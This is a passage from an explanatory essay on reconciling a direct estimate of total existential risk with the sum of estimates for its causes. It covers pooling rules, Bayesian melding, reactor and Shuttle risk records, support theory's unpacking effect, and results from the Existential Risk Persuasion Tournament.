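Treating the 3% as a prior and the 15% as the result of updating it is right only if she learned something while listing the causes. Going from 3% to 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 5.7, so she would need evidence of that strength that she didn't have when she said 3%. If she made both estimates in one afternoon without reading anything, she used the same knowledge in two ways, and at least one of the answers is wrong. Multiplying the odds of the two estimates would be even worse, since it gives about 0.5%, far below both.

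Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare a person whose estimates disagree to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together. The surveyor assumes that all the measurements contain errors and looks for the set of true values that fits them best, rather than treating one measurement as the prior and the others as evidence. Their mathematics is the same whether two estimates come from one person using two methods or from two people, but the difference can matter a lot in practice, because one person's methods probably share more mistakes.

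If she did learn something along the way, she should update both estimates on it before reconciling them. Suppose she read a report that should double her odds of catastrophe, but she used it only to estimate the parts. Applying it to her direct estimate raises that estimate from 3% to 5.8%, which leaves the gap between 5.8% and 15% to explain.

### Adjusting every judgement at once

The statistician Leonard Savage observed that when our opinions conflict, we keep the ones we are sure of and give up the ones we are unsure of, but he complained that probability theory didn't explain what "sure" means here. Lindley and colleagues explain it by treating each stated probability as a consistent underlying opinion plus a random error. The larger the typical error, the less sure the person is. In their example, a man had assigned probabilities to five ways he might die. They asked him for a range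 around each estimate and took a wider range to mean a larger error. His probabilities added up to only 83%, so if all five were equally reliable, each should go up by 3.4 points to bring the total to 100%.

The same method works for a total and its parts. Write *q* for the direct estimate of the total and *q*<sub>i</sub> for the estimates of the parts. Let *v* and *v*<sub>i</sub> be the variances of their errors, which are the average squared errors. If the errors are independent, the total that fits best is

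$$T=\frac{V\,q+v\sum_i q_i}{V+v},\qquad V=\sum_i v_i$$

When the parts are less reliable, *V* is larger and the answer is closer to the direct estimate. The parts then have to change to add up to *T*, and those with the largest variances change the most.

If all four of the reader's estimates have the same variance, *V* is three times *v* and her total is 6%. Each part falls by 3 points, leaving AI at 7%, pandemics at 0% and everything else at an impossible −1%. The mistake was to assume that an estimate of 2% is likely to be wrong by as many percentage points as an estimate of 10%. Lindley and colleagues often prefer to measure errors in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by some factor, so small probabilities have small errors in percentage points.

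### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose the two totals have independent errors that are equally large in log-odds, and the reader has no strong opinion about the answer apart from these two estimates. The best estimate is then halfway between their log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{97}\times\frac{15}{85}}\approx0.074$$

This is a probability of about 6.9%. The ordinary average of 3% and 15% is 9.0%.

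Which of these is better depends on how she thinks the estimates go wrong. If she thinks one method is sound and the other worthless, but can't tell which, 9.0% is correct, because it comes from the formula for an argument that may be unsound, with a 50% chance for each method. If she thinks both methods are roughly right but each could be off by some factor, 6.9% is more suitable. General doubt about her numbers fits the second case. The first fits better when the whole gap comes from a single argument that is either right or wrong, such as an argument that AI will turn against its makers.

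The two rules also behave differently when the reader updates on new evidence or divides up the total. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether she combines the estimates before or after updating them, a property called *external Bayesianity*, which Azaiez (2009) mentions in *Aggregation in Decision Problems*. If the new evidence has a Bayes factor of 4, she ends at 22.8% in either order. With the ordinary average, she ends at 28.3% if she averages first and 26.2% if she updates first.

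The ordinary average has a different advantage, called *marginalization*. The combined probability of an event doesn't depend on how we divide the event into smaller ones. For example, suppose her direct 3% consisted of 0.5 percentage points for AI and 2.5 for everything else, while her sum had 10 for AI and 5 for everything else. Averaging each part and adding the averages still gives 9.0%. But if she takes geometric means of the probabilities for AI, everything else and no catastrophe, and rescales them to add up to 100%, her total risk is 6.0% instead of the 6.9% she gets without dividing it.

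When the estimates differ by a factor of five, the choice of rule changes the answer by about 2 points. It mattered more for Robins, whose estimates differed by a factor of nearly 50.

### What justifies the weights

Equal weights make sense only if the two totals are equally reliable. The sum may be more reliable, because errors in the parts can cancel. Suppose each of the reader's estimates, including the direct one, is typically wrong by half its value. The errors in the parts are then 5, 1.5 and 1 percentage points. If they are independent, the typical error in the sum is

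$$\sqrt{5^2+1.5^2+1^2}\approx5.3\text{ points}$$

or 35% of the 15%. The direct estimate has an error of 50% of its value. Since weights are inversely proportional to squared errors, the sum should get about twice as much weight. Averaging the log-odds with weights of one third and two thirds gives 9.0%, which matches the ordinary average only by coincidence.

The errors in the parts don't cancel if they all go in the same direction, which could happen if she finds every vividly described danger too convincing. The sum is then no more reliable than the direct estimate, so we return to 6.9%.

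According to *Judgmental Decomposition*, breaking up an estimate works best when the whole is hard to estimate and people can estimate the parts with smaller relative errors. Total existential risk meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful, since an estimate of the risk from AI is no easier to check than an estimate of the total.

It also matters whether she adds the parts or multiplies them. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. If she adds up five causes and overestimates each by 20%, her total is 20% too high. If she multiplies the probabilities of five steps that would lead to a catastrophe and overestimates each by 20%, her result is about 2.5 times the correct value.

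#### Shared evidence

The two totals probably share some errors too, because they come from the same person. Let *d* and *s* be the typical errors of the direct estimate and the sum in log-odds, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The best weight for the direct estimate is

$$w=\frac{s^2-\rho\,ds}{d^2+s^2-2\rho\,ds}$$

When the two are equally reliable, *w* is one half whatever the correlation. When the sum is twice as reliable by the measure above, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the weight on the direct estimate from 33% to 18%, which raises the total from 9.0% to 11.3%. At a correlation of about 0.7, the direct estimate gets no weight, because it is then just a noisier version of the sum and adds no information beyond it.

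Lindley and colleagues found that correlated errors usually have little effect on the reconciled probability but a large effect on how much we can trust it. In their example, someone puts the chance of an energy crisis at 70%, but also says it is 50% if there is a breakthrough in solar power and 80% if there isn't, and thinks a breakthrough is as likely as not. Those last three answers imply 65%. The reconciled estimate is 67% with or without correlated errors. It is three times as precise as the original 70% if the errors are uncorrelated, but only one and a half times as precise if their correlation is 0.5. However, 65% and 70% are so close that no choice of weights could have changed the answer much. A reader whose two estimates are 3% and 15% can't assume that correlations will have so little effect on the reconciled probability.

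All these averages assume that the two estimates draw mostly on the same evidence. Suppose instead that she started at 1%, that general evidence alone would take her to 3%, and that entirely separate evidence about particular causes would take her from 1% to 15%. She should then apply both Bayes factors to the 1%:

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{3/97}{1/99}\times\frac{15/85}{1/99}\approx0.54$$

Her total is 35%, more than twice her higher estimate. A written record of what went into each estimate helps her judge how closely her situation matches this case. Most people's situations don't match it closely, because their general sense of danger already includes what they have heard about AI and nuclear weapons.

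| How the reader combines 3% and 15% | Total | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 9.0% | One method is right and the other worthless, with equal chances |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | Both are equally reliable, and errors multiply the odds |
| The same, with two thirds of the weight on the sum | 9.0% | Independent errors in the parts partly cancel |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 between the totals | 11.3% | The totals also share many of their errors |
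| Applying both Bayes factors to 1% | 35% | The two estimates use entirely separate evidence |

Once she has chosen a total, she has to adjust the parts so that they add up to it. If she chooses 9.0%, she must cut 6 percentage points from them. Dividing the cut in proportion to the variances takes 5.3 points from AI, 0.5 from pandemics and 0.2 from the rest, which leaves about 4.7%, 2.5% and 1.8%. Most of the cut comes from AI because that estimate has by far the largest error in percentage points.

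### Bayesian melding

Statisticians face the same problem when they model population growth or epidemics. A researcher may have one opinion about a model's inputs, such as birth and death rates, and another about its output, such as population size. Running the inputs through the model gives a second opinion about the output, which usually differs from the researcher's original one. *Bayesian melding* combines the two opinions about the output, works out what the result implies for the inputs, and then updates on data.

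In our case the inputs are the component risks and the output is the total. Write θ for a possible set of component risks and *T* for the total it leads to. The melded opinion about the components is

$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;p_{\text{parts}}(\theta)\left(\frac{p_{\text{direct}}(T)}{p_{\text{implied}}(T)}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *p*<sub>parts</sub> is her original opinion about the components, *p*<sub>implied</sub> is what that opinion implies about the total, and *p*<sub>direct</sub> is her direct opinion about the total. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the implied opinion.

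Suppose she thinks that either AI is dangerous, engineered pandemics are, or neither is. Total risk is 21% in the first two cases and 1% in the third. Her study of the causes gives the three cases probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, so a high-risk world (either of the first two cases) has a 70% chance and the average risk is 15%. Her direct opinion gives a high-risk world only a 10% chance, for an average risk of 3%. With equal weights, melding gives a high-risk world a 34% chance. It divides this between AI and pandemics in the original ratio of 5 to 2, into about 24% and 10%, because her direct opinion had no bearing on which of the two was dangerous. Her total risk is then 7.7%, instead of the 6.9% she would get by combining the two final estimates, because melding combines her opinions about how dangerous the world might be.

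Melding mainly requires that the model connecting the inputs to the output be correct. If she has left out a major cause, her parts shouldn't add up to the true total, and melding would distort them to make them fit. The result also depends heavily on the weight α. Statisticians can sometimes estimate such weights from data, but nobody has data on existential catastrophes.

### When updating the whole and updating the parts agree

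Even if a reader's direct estimate equals the sum of its parts, the two can disagree after she updates on new evidence, because applying the evidence to the total can give a different result from applying it to each part and then recombining them. Engineers have studied this choice for decades because they face it whenever they test a machine. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) shows that how finely one divides a quantity and how one recombines the parts can each change the estimate significantly.

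Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, examines a system with two parts that fails if either part fails. In ten tests it fails once, because of the first part. An analyst who starts with a flat prior for the whole system's failure rate arrives at 2/12, or 16.7%. An analyst who starts with a flat prior for each part gets 2/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second, so the chance that the system fails is

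$$1-\frac{10}{12}\times\frac{11}{12}\approx23.6\%$$

Guarro explains that the two analysts began with different beliefs. Before any tests, the flat prior for the system implies an average system failure rate of 50%, while the flat priors for the parts imply 75%. Nobody can consistently use flat priors to express ignorance about both the parts and the whole. If we derive the system's prior from the parts and then update it on one failure in ten, we get 23.9%, very close to the 23.6%. The remaining difference arises because "one failure in ten" leaves out which part failed.

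Mismatched priors also explain why Laplace's rule gives about ten times as much total risk when applied separately to ten causes as when applied once to all of them together.

Azaiez uses the term *perfect aggregation* for the case where updating the overall estimate directly and updating its parts give the same result, and he describes exactly when this happens. In his example, a consulting firm wants to estimate the chance that a request will succeed, which requires approval from four experts in turn. Two of the last six requests succeeded. Updating the overall chance directly gives 22.4%. Updating the chance of approval by each expert separately gives 26.7% if the fourth expert made all four rejections and 19.1% if the third did.

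Perfect aggregation requires the analyst's prior for each expert to be equivalent to having watched that expert handle some number of earlier requests. The number that reached each expert after the first must equal the number the previous expert accepted. Her prior knowledge must therefore be equivalent to a record of requests passing through the whole system. Separate knowledge about any one expert breaks this condition.

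Nearly all our knowledge of existential risks comes from studying them separately. Virologists study viruses and astronomers track asteroids, but nobody has seen the whole system fail. We should therefore expect the two ways of updating to disagree. Johnson (2010), in *Bayesian aggregation error?*, argues that such disagreement is not a fault in Bayesian methods, which would be defective only if it never occurred. We should apply evidence at the level it concerns. For example, a near miss with nuclear weapons should change the estimate for nuclear war first, and the total only through that estimate.

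Azaiez and Bier (1996) consider analyzing the parts more accurate but more expensive than analyzing the whole. Their comparison assumes that the analyst has sensible priors for the parts and knows how they fit together, but engineers have often lacked both.

### Nuclear reactors

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged. They list the combinations of failures that could cause damage, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared the method's predictions with the record. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and he counted eight cases of core damage, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years.

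| | Core damage, in reactor-years per accident | Accidents expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed record | 1,900 | 8 (observed) |
| Prediction for the EPR (Areva) | 1.4 million | 0.01 |
| Prediction for the AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2 million | 0.008 |
| Prediction for the VVER (Rosatom) | 10 million | 0.002 |

The predictions are for newer designs than the reactors that failed, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But Raju finds that the predictions still don't fit the accident record even if he assumes that safety improved exponentially over time. That makes the predictions hard to believe, although accidents in old reactors can't fully test a new design.

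A higher predicted rate fits the record better but still seems too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants assessments to put core damage below 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, we would expect 1.5 accidents in the worldwide record. Raju counts three reactors at Fukushima separately, although one tsunami wrecked them all. If we count them as one accident, the total is six, and the chance of six or more at that rate is about 1 in 200. However, the American goal doesn't apply to other countries' reactors, and only one of the accidents, at Three Mile Island, was in the United States.

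*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) recounts how critics made similar comparisons after Fukushima. George Apostolakis, then one of the agency's commissioners, worried that the critics had oversimplified. He had a point, since a worldwide average combines many designs and countries and may be badly wrong for any one plant. But the average is the right place to start when estimating how often reactors fail in general.

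The predictions probably came out too low because the analysts multiplied small probabilities as if the failures were independent. Raju cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that three subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

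Allowing for the chance that the argument is unsound partly corrects this. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the AP1000 analysis misses something important, and that the reactor would then be as dangerous as the historical average. The estimated chance of core damage rises from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 170,000 per year. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, recommend supplementing component analysis with statistics on accidents, including less serious ones that could have led to core damage. They consider component analysis least reliable for estimating the overall level of risk.

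### The Space Shuttle

Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, ended in the loss of the vehicle and its crew, a rate of about 1 in 68. According to collectSPACE, when the Shuttle began flying, managers thought the chance of a loss was 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a different official figure from before *Challenger*, 1 in 10,000.

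Two losses in 135 flights favour the engineers' estimate over 1 in 100,000 by a Bayes factor of about 260,000, and over 1 in 10,000 by about 2,700. Even someone who had been 99.9% sure that the managers were right should have changed her mind.

NASA later concluded that the engineers had been too optimistic about the early flights. Its reassessment put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of *Challenger*. At those rates, we would expect 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights. There was only one, but the chance of one or none was about 25%, so the record is consistent with the reassessment but doesn't confirm it.

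The reassessment itself used a component model, so it does not show that direct estimates beat component analysis. *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that NASA combined its current model of the Shuttle with what it had learned from 30 years of flights and applied this to the earlier missions. One of the lessons in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* is that designers should make more use of probabilistic risk assessment. The joint that failed on *Challenger* had a long history of damage on earlier flights, so a careful study of the parts might have revealed the danger.

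But component analysis without such experience has a poor record for rockets. Guarro reports that predictions from component data typically underestimated the failure rates of launch vehicles by a factor of ten or more. Engineers had measured most of the components' failure rates in gentler conditions than a launch, and the adjustments for vibration and heat were little better than guesses. Some analysts therefore start from the record of whole vehicles, which suggests a failure rate between 1% and 10% for medium and large rockets, and then divide this among the parts.

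### Risks with no record

The direct estimates for reactors and rockets did well because they rested on counts of actual failures. A direct estimate of total existential risk can't rest on such counts, because humanity's record of survival contains no failures, and most of that record provides little evidence about new technologies. The reader's 3% is therefore much more like the managers' confidence before the first launch than like the record of past launches.

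We also can't assume that all estimates of existential risk err in the same direction as the engineers' did. Their component analyses came out too low, mainly because they left out causes or treated safeguards as independent. That is a reason to distrust an estimate of 1 in a million based on several safeguards all having to fail. But it doesn't show that a 10% estimate for AI is too low, because such an estimate usually depends on broad judgements rather than on multiplying many tiny failure rates, and broad judgements can err in either direction.

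Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and concluded that there is no single best method. One approach they describe, which can be partly checked, treats an unprecedented catastrophe as the end of a chain of events that have happened before and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Several groups have used it to estimate the risk that experiments on influenza viruses will cause a pandemic. Researchers can test the first steps against records of laboratory accidents, much as minor accidents help to test reactor models, but they have no records for the last step, from a terrible pandemic to the permanent loss of humanity's potential. An error in that step changes the answer just as much as an error in the others.

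The engineering cases therefore don't show whether the reader should trust her 3% or her 15%. She can learn more by looking for the source of the gap. Her estimate for AI is 10%, more than three times her direct estimate of the total, so she can't have given AI that much weight when she said 3%. If she wasn't thinking about AI, she should discard the 3%, because it leaves out something she knows. If she was thinking about AI and still said 3%, she probably doesn't believe her 10%, and should reconsider the arguments that led her to it. She needs a pooling rule only for any disagreement that remains.

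## How the choice and listing of risks distorts the total

When a reader's estimates of specific risks add up to 15% and her direct estimate of the total risk is 3%, the way she made her list may explain some of the gap. She probably listed the dangers that already worried her, and psychologists have found that people tend to judge an outcome more likely when someone names the ways it could happen.

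### Why the least understood risks look worst

Ben Garfinkel observes in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that researchers worry most about the existential risks that are hardest to analyse. Ord gives his highest estimate to AI, and he calls the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in his book. Climate researchers can use tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. When Garfinkel wrote, researchers studying misaligned AI had mostly abstract arguments, rough analogies and observations of AI systems that would probably differ greatly from later ones.

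He thinks rational people would end up in this position. When someone first hears of one of the most plausible dangers, it can be reasonable to think there is a 10% chance that it is a major risk, meaning that it leads to catastrophe by default. There is then about a 90% chance that a clearer understanding would show that it isn't. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, many serious people feared overpopulation, and later evidence showed that it wasn't a major risk. If nobody can study a danger well, its probability stays at 10%.

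In his analogy, each of two slot machines either always pays out or never does, with a 10% chance that it always does. The player can't see the payouts. The first machine has a model number, so the player can ask the manufacturer about it, but the second has no markings. The player will most likely learn that the first machine never pays and still give the second a 10% chance, so he is right to prefer the second.

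This may seem to break the rule that someone who expects to lower an estimate should lower it now. But the rule concerns the average of the possible new estimates, and here the average is unchanged:

$$0.9\times0\%+0.1\times100\%=10\%$$

The estimate will probably fall, but if it rises instead, the change would be nine times as large. A person can therefore predict that future observers will think she was too worried about AI and still have no reason to lower her estimate today.

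One commenter objected that 10% is too high to start with. Many ideas provoke the reaction that they might be a huge threat, and the commenter would expect to dismiss about 99% of them later. Even if each dismissed danger keeps a 1% risk and the others turn out to be certain doom, the starting estimate should be at most

$$0.99\times1\%+0.01\times100\%\approx2\%$$

Garfinkel replied that he meant only a handful of dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and nanotechnology. For a typical fear, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1%. The commenter had already said that 10% could be reasonable if many people who had studied a danger were still worried. The two seem to disagree mainly about the reference class, and neither has counted how often dangers of this kind turn out to be real.

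The outcomes of the other dangers also provide some evidence about how often first impressions are right. Suppose a reader thinks that first impressions like hers are right either one time in five or one time in a hundred, and considers both rates equally likely. She initially gives each danger a 10.5% chance of being serious. If three comparable dangers then turn out to be minor, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 35%, and her estimate for a danger she can't study falls to 7.6%. The player in Garfinkel's analogy wouldn't make this adjustment, because he already knows how common paying machines are.

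### Why the highest estimates are usually too high

Unlike Garfinkel's 10%, a raw estimate, such as the output of a rough model, isn't adjusted for how weak the evidence is. Suppose there are 100 possible dangers, of which 20 are serious and carry a 10% risk, and 80 are minor and carry a 1% risk. Studies report the right figure for 80% of each group and the other group's figure for the rest. They will report 10% for 16 serious dangers and 16 minor ones, so the average risk of those 32 is 5.5%. They will report 1% for the other 68, of which 4 are serious, so the average risk of those is about 1.5%.

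This is an example of *regression to the mean*. Extreme estimates are usually extreme partly because of error, so the best guess lies between the estimate and the average. Let *m* be the average risk and *x* a raw estimate of one risk. If the true risks vary around *m* with a typical spread of τ, and the estimates have a typical error of σ, the best guess is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

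The formula is exact when the true risks and the errors both follow bell curves. If the true risks average 2%, a raw estimate of 10% becomes 8.4% when its typical error is half the spread of the true risks, and 3.6% when its typical error is twice that spread. Estimates of poorly understood risks have larger errors, so they need larger corrections.

A commenter on Garfinkel's post compares choosing which risks to study to a gambling problem in which a player has to discover which machines pay best. A good strategy is to try the machines that *might* pay a lot, even though most of them won't. Similarly, researchers may be right to spend more time on uncertain dangers even if they don't consider them more probable.

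It isn't obvious which average to use for the correction, since the average risk across every danger anyone has ever feared is far lower than the average across the few that experts still take seriously. The correction applies only to raw figures, because a final estimate may already include it. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they tend to cancel in the total when a study lists every danger, but listing only the dangers that looked alarming inflates the total.

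### Missing branches

Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams whose branches group the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a branch is missing. They used trees with four to eight branches for the event "a car fails to start".

In one experiment, experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics divided 100 imagined cases among the branches. Another group of mechanics got the same tree with three branches removed. The cases from those branches should all have gone to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

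Suppose the missing branches accounted for 40 cases and "all other problems" for 5. With the shorter tree, "all other problems" should have risen to 45, but people would have given it only 25 and spread the other 20 cases over the branches they could see. Because the total was fixed at 100, they had to assign those cases to some branch. An estimate of existential risk has no fixed total, so when someone forgets a cause, its probability can go to "no catastrophe" instead. This is a reason to suspect that people give too little probability to unforeseen risks.

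Other researchers have found the same effect. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and concluded that it occurs mainly because people judge the missing causes by how easily they come to mind. Uncertainty about which category a cause belongs to made the problem worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but didn't eliminate it. Experts on existential risk may therefore be better than other people at estimating what their lists leave out, but we shouldn't expect them to get it right.

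Splitting a branch causes a different error. According to *Fault Trees*, people considered a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches, though adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Someone who lists "accidental releases" and "bioterrorism" separately may therefore give them a higher total probability than she would give "engineered pandemics" as a single entry.

### How naming the parts raises the whole

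Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description has some amount of *support*, the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If *s*(*H*) is the support for a hypothesis and *s*(*A*) the support for its alternative, the judged probability is

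$$P(H,A)=\frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(A)}$$

Naming the parts of a hypothesis, which psychologists call *unpacking*, usually makes people judge the hypothesis more probable by reminding them of possibilities they had overlooked. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases describe the same event.

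Suppose a reader gives "an existential catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 19, so she judges the probability of a catastrophe to be 1/20, or 5%. She then considers AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes separately, and gives them supports of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The total support for a catastrophe is now 2.2, and its judged probability is 2.2/21.2, or 10.4%. Her estimate has roughly doubled, although she has learned nothing new about any of the risks.

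People might raise their estimates because they take the list as a hint that the researcher thinks those causes are likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equals the last digit of that person's phone number. Nobody could take that digit as a hint, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford made the same kind of error about a hypothetical emergency room patient.

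Two further results are relevant to existential risk. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies, such as how many cases out of 100, than when they estimated the probability of a single case. It was stronger when the evidence was compatible with several possibilities. For example, news that governments are failing to cooperate is compatible with a pandemic, a nuclear war and an AI disaster, so a reader who considers each danger in turn may raise the three estimates by more, combined, than she would raise a single estimate of the total.

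Unpacking doesn't always inflate the total. Support theory predicts that when people judge a hypothesis and its negation, the two probabilities add up to 100%. But when Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others about the reverse, the average answers added up to less than 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Sums below 100% seem most likely when people know little that supports either answer, which is often true of existential risks. A high total from a long list is therefore a reason to check for inflation, but it doesn't prove it.

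Long lists also inflate a total because people are bad at judging very small probabilities. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated common ones. Someone who never assigns a risk less than 1% will reach a total of at least 63% after listing 100 independent risks, even if most of them are negligible.

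### Detailed scenarios

Studies of a specific risk often describe step by step how a catastrophe could happen. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter from a CIA book on intelligence analysis, warns that building such a scenario makes the event easier to imagine, so it seems more likely. A scenario with three independent steps, each with a 70% chance, has a probability of about 34%, and a fourth such step lowers it to 24%. But people tend to average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which gives 70% in both cases. Adding a plausible detail can even make the whole scenario seem more likely.

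On the other hand, people who never imagine alternatives can be too sure of what they expect. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts on world politics who were strongly committed to a theory and disliked open questions tended to deny that events they could already explain had nearly turned out differently. When Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios, they became more open to other outcomes, but also gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

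A sum above 100% is easy to notice and correct. But if a reader's estimates of existential risks add up to 15% when they should add up to 5%, she can't detect the error from the laws of probability alone.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier asked people about total risk and about particular causes, so we can compare the two. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and later showed the teams one another's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts after every stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours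 in total. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what the other participants would say.

The table shows the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, as Rose Hadshar and the institute reported them. Here, catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

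| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the medians above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause (separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

For extinction, the median total is more than twice the sum of the medians for the listed causes. Support theory predicts the opposite. Taken literally, the medians imply that more than half of the risk comes from causes that aren't in the table. That would be surprising, because people usually assign too little probability to whatever a list leaves out.

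We can't read the medians for individual causes literally, because they need not add up to the median total. Say three forecasters each put the total at 3%, one entirely because of AI, one because of nuclear war and one because of pandemics. The median total is 3%, but the median for each cause is zero, because two of the three forecasters give it no chance. The medians for the causes can also add up to more than the median total. If each forecaster gives 3% to two of the causes and each leaves out a different one, the median total is 6%, but the three medians add up to 9%.

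If the same people had given the higher estimates for every cause, the medians would have added up. Estimates for different risks were highly correlated in the tournament, so using medians may have less effect there than in these examples. The organisers also asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament, so the sets of respondents differed. To find out whether listing causes changed anyone's total, we would need to compare each person's total with their own estimates for the parts.

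The experts' median total was 6%. AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the experts' median for nuclear war as 0.55%. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction from engineered pandemics about 140 times the superforecasters'. If that ratio held for the whole period, the experts' figure would be about 1.4%, and the three causes would add up to about 5%. This is close to 6%, but the medians come from different groups of specialists, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

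Garfinkel expects people to disagree most about risks that are hard to analyse, because estimates of those risks depend more on priors. Experts and superforecasters did disagree most about AI in percentage points, but as a ratio they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. People have studied nuclear weapons for 80 years, but there is no record of how often a nuclear war leads to extinction.

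#### How accurate the forecasters have been

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much. A reader might hope to choose between 1% and 6% by checking which group has predicted better so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to be resolved.

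Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four measures of AI progress, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

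The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, but the groups' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. Forecasters who were accurate on these questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of existential risk than the others, so the results don't help us choose between 1% and 6%. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI progress are some reason to trust their estimate of the risk from AI less, but forecasting progress is different from forecasting whether AI will cause extinction.

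Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. Among the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may just know one another's opinions well.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good short-term proxies for existential risk are hard to find. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

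#### Who took part and how the questions were worded

The choice of forecasters can distort a total as much as the choice of risks. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might have raised their estimates, but nobody has tested this.

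The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Another commenter thinks much of the difference may come from the examples of very rare events that accompanied the odds. An employee of the institute expects a smaller effect for experts, who mostly had opinions beforehand, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect could exceed the gap between 1% and 6%.

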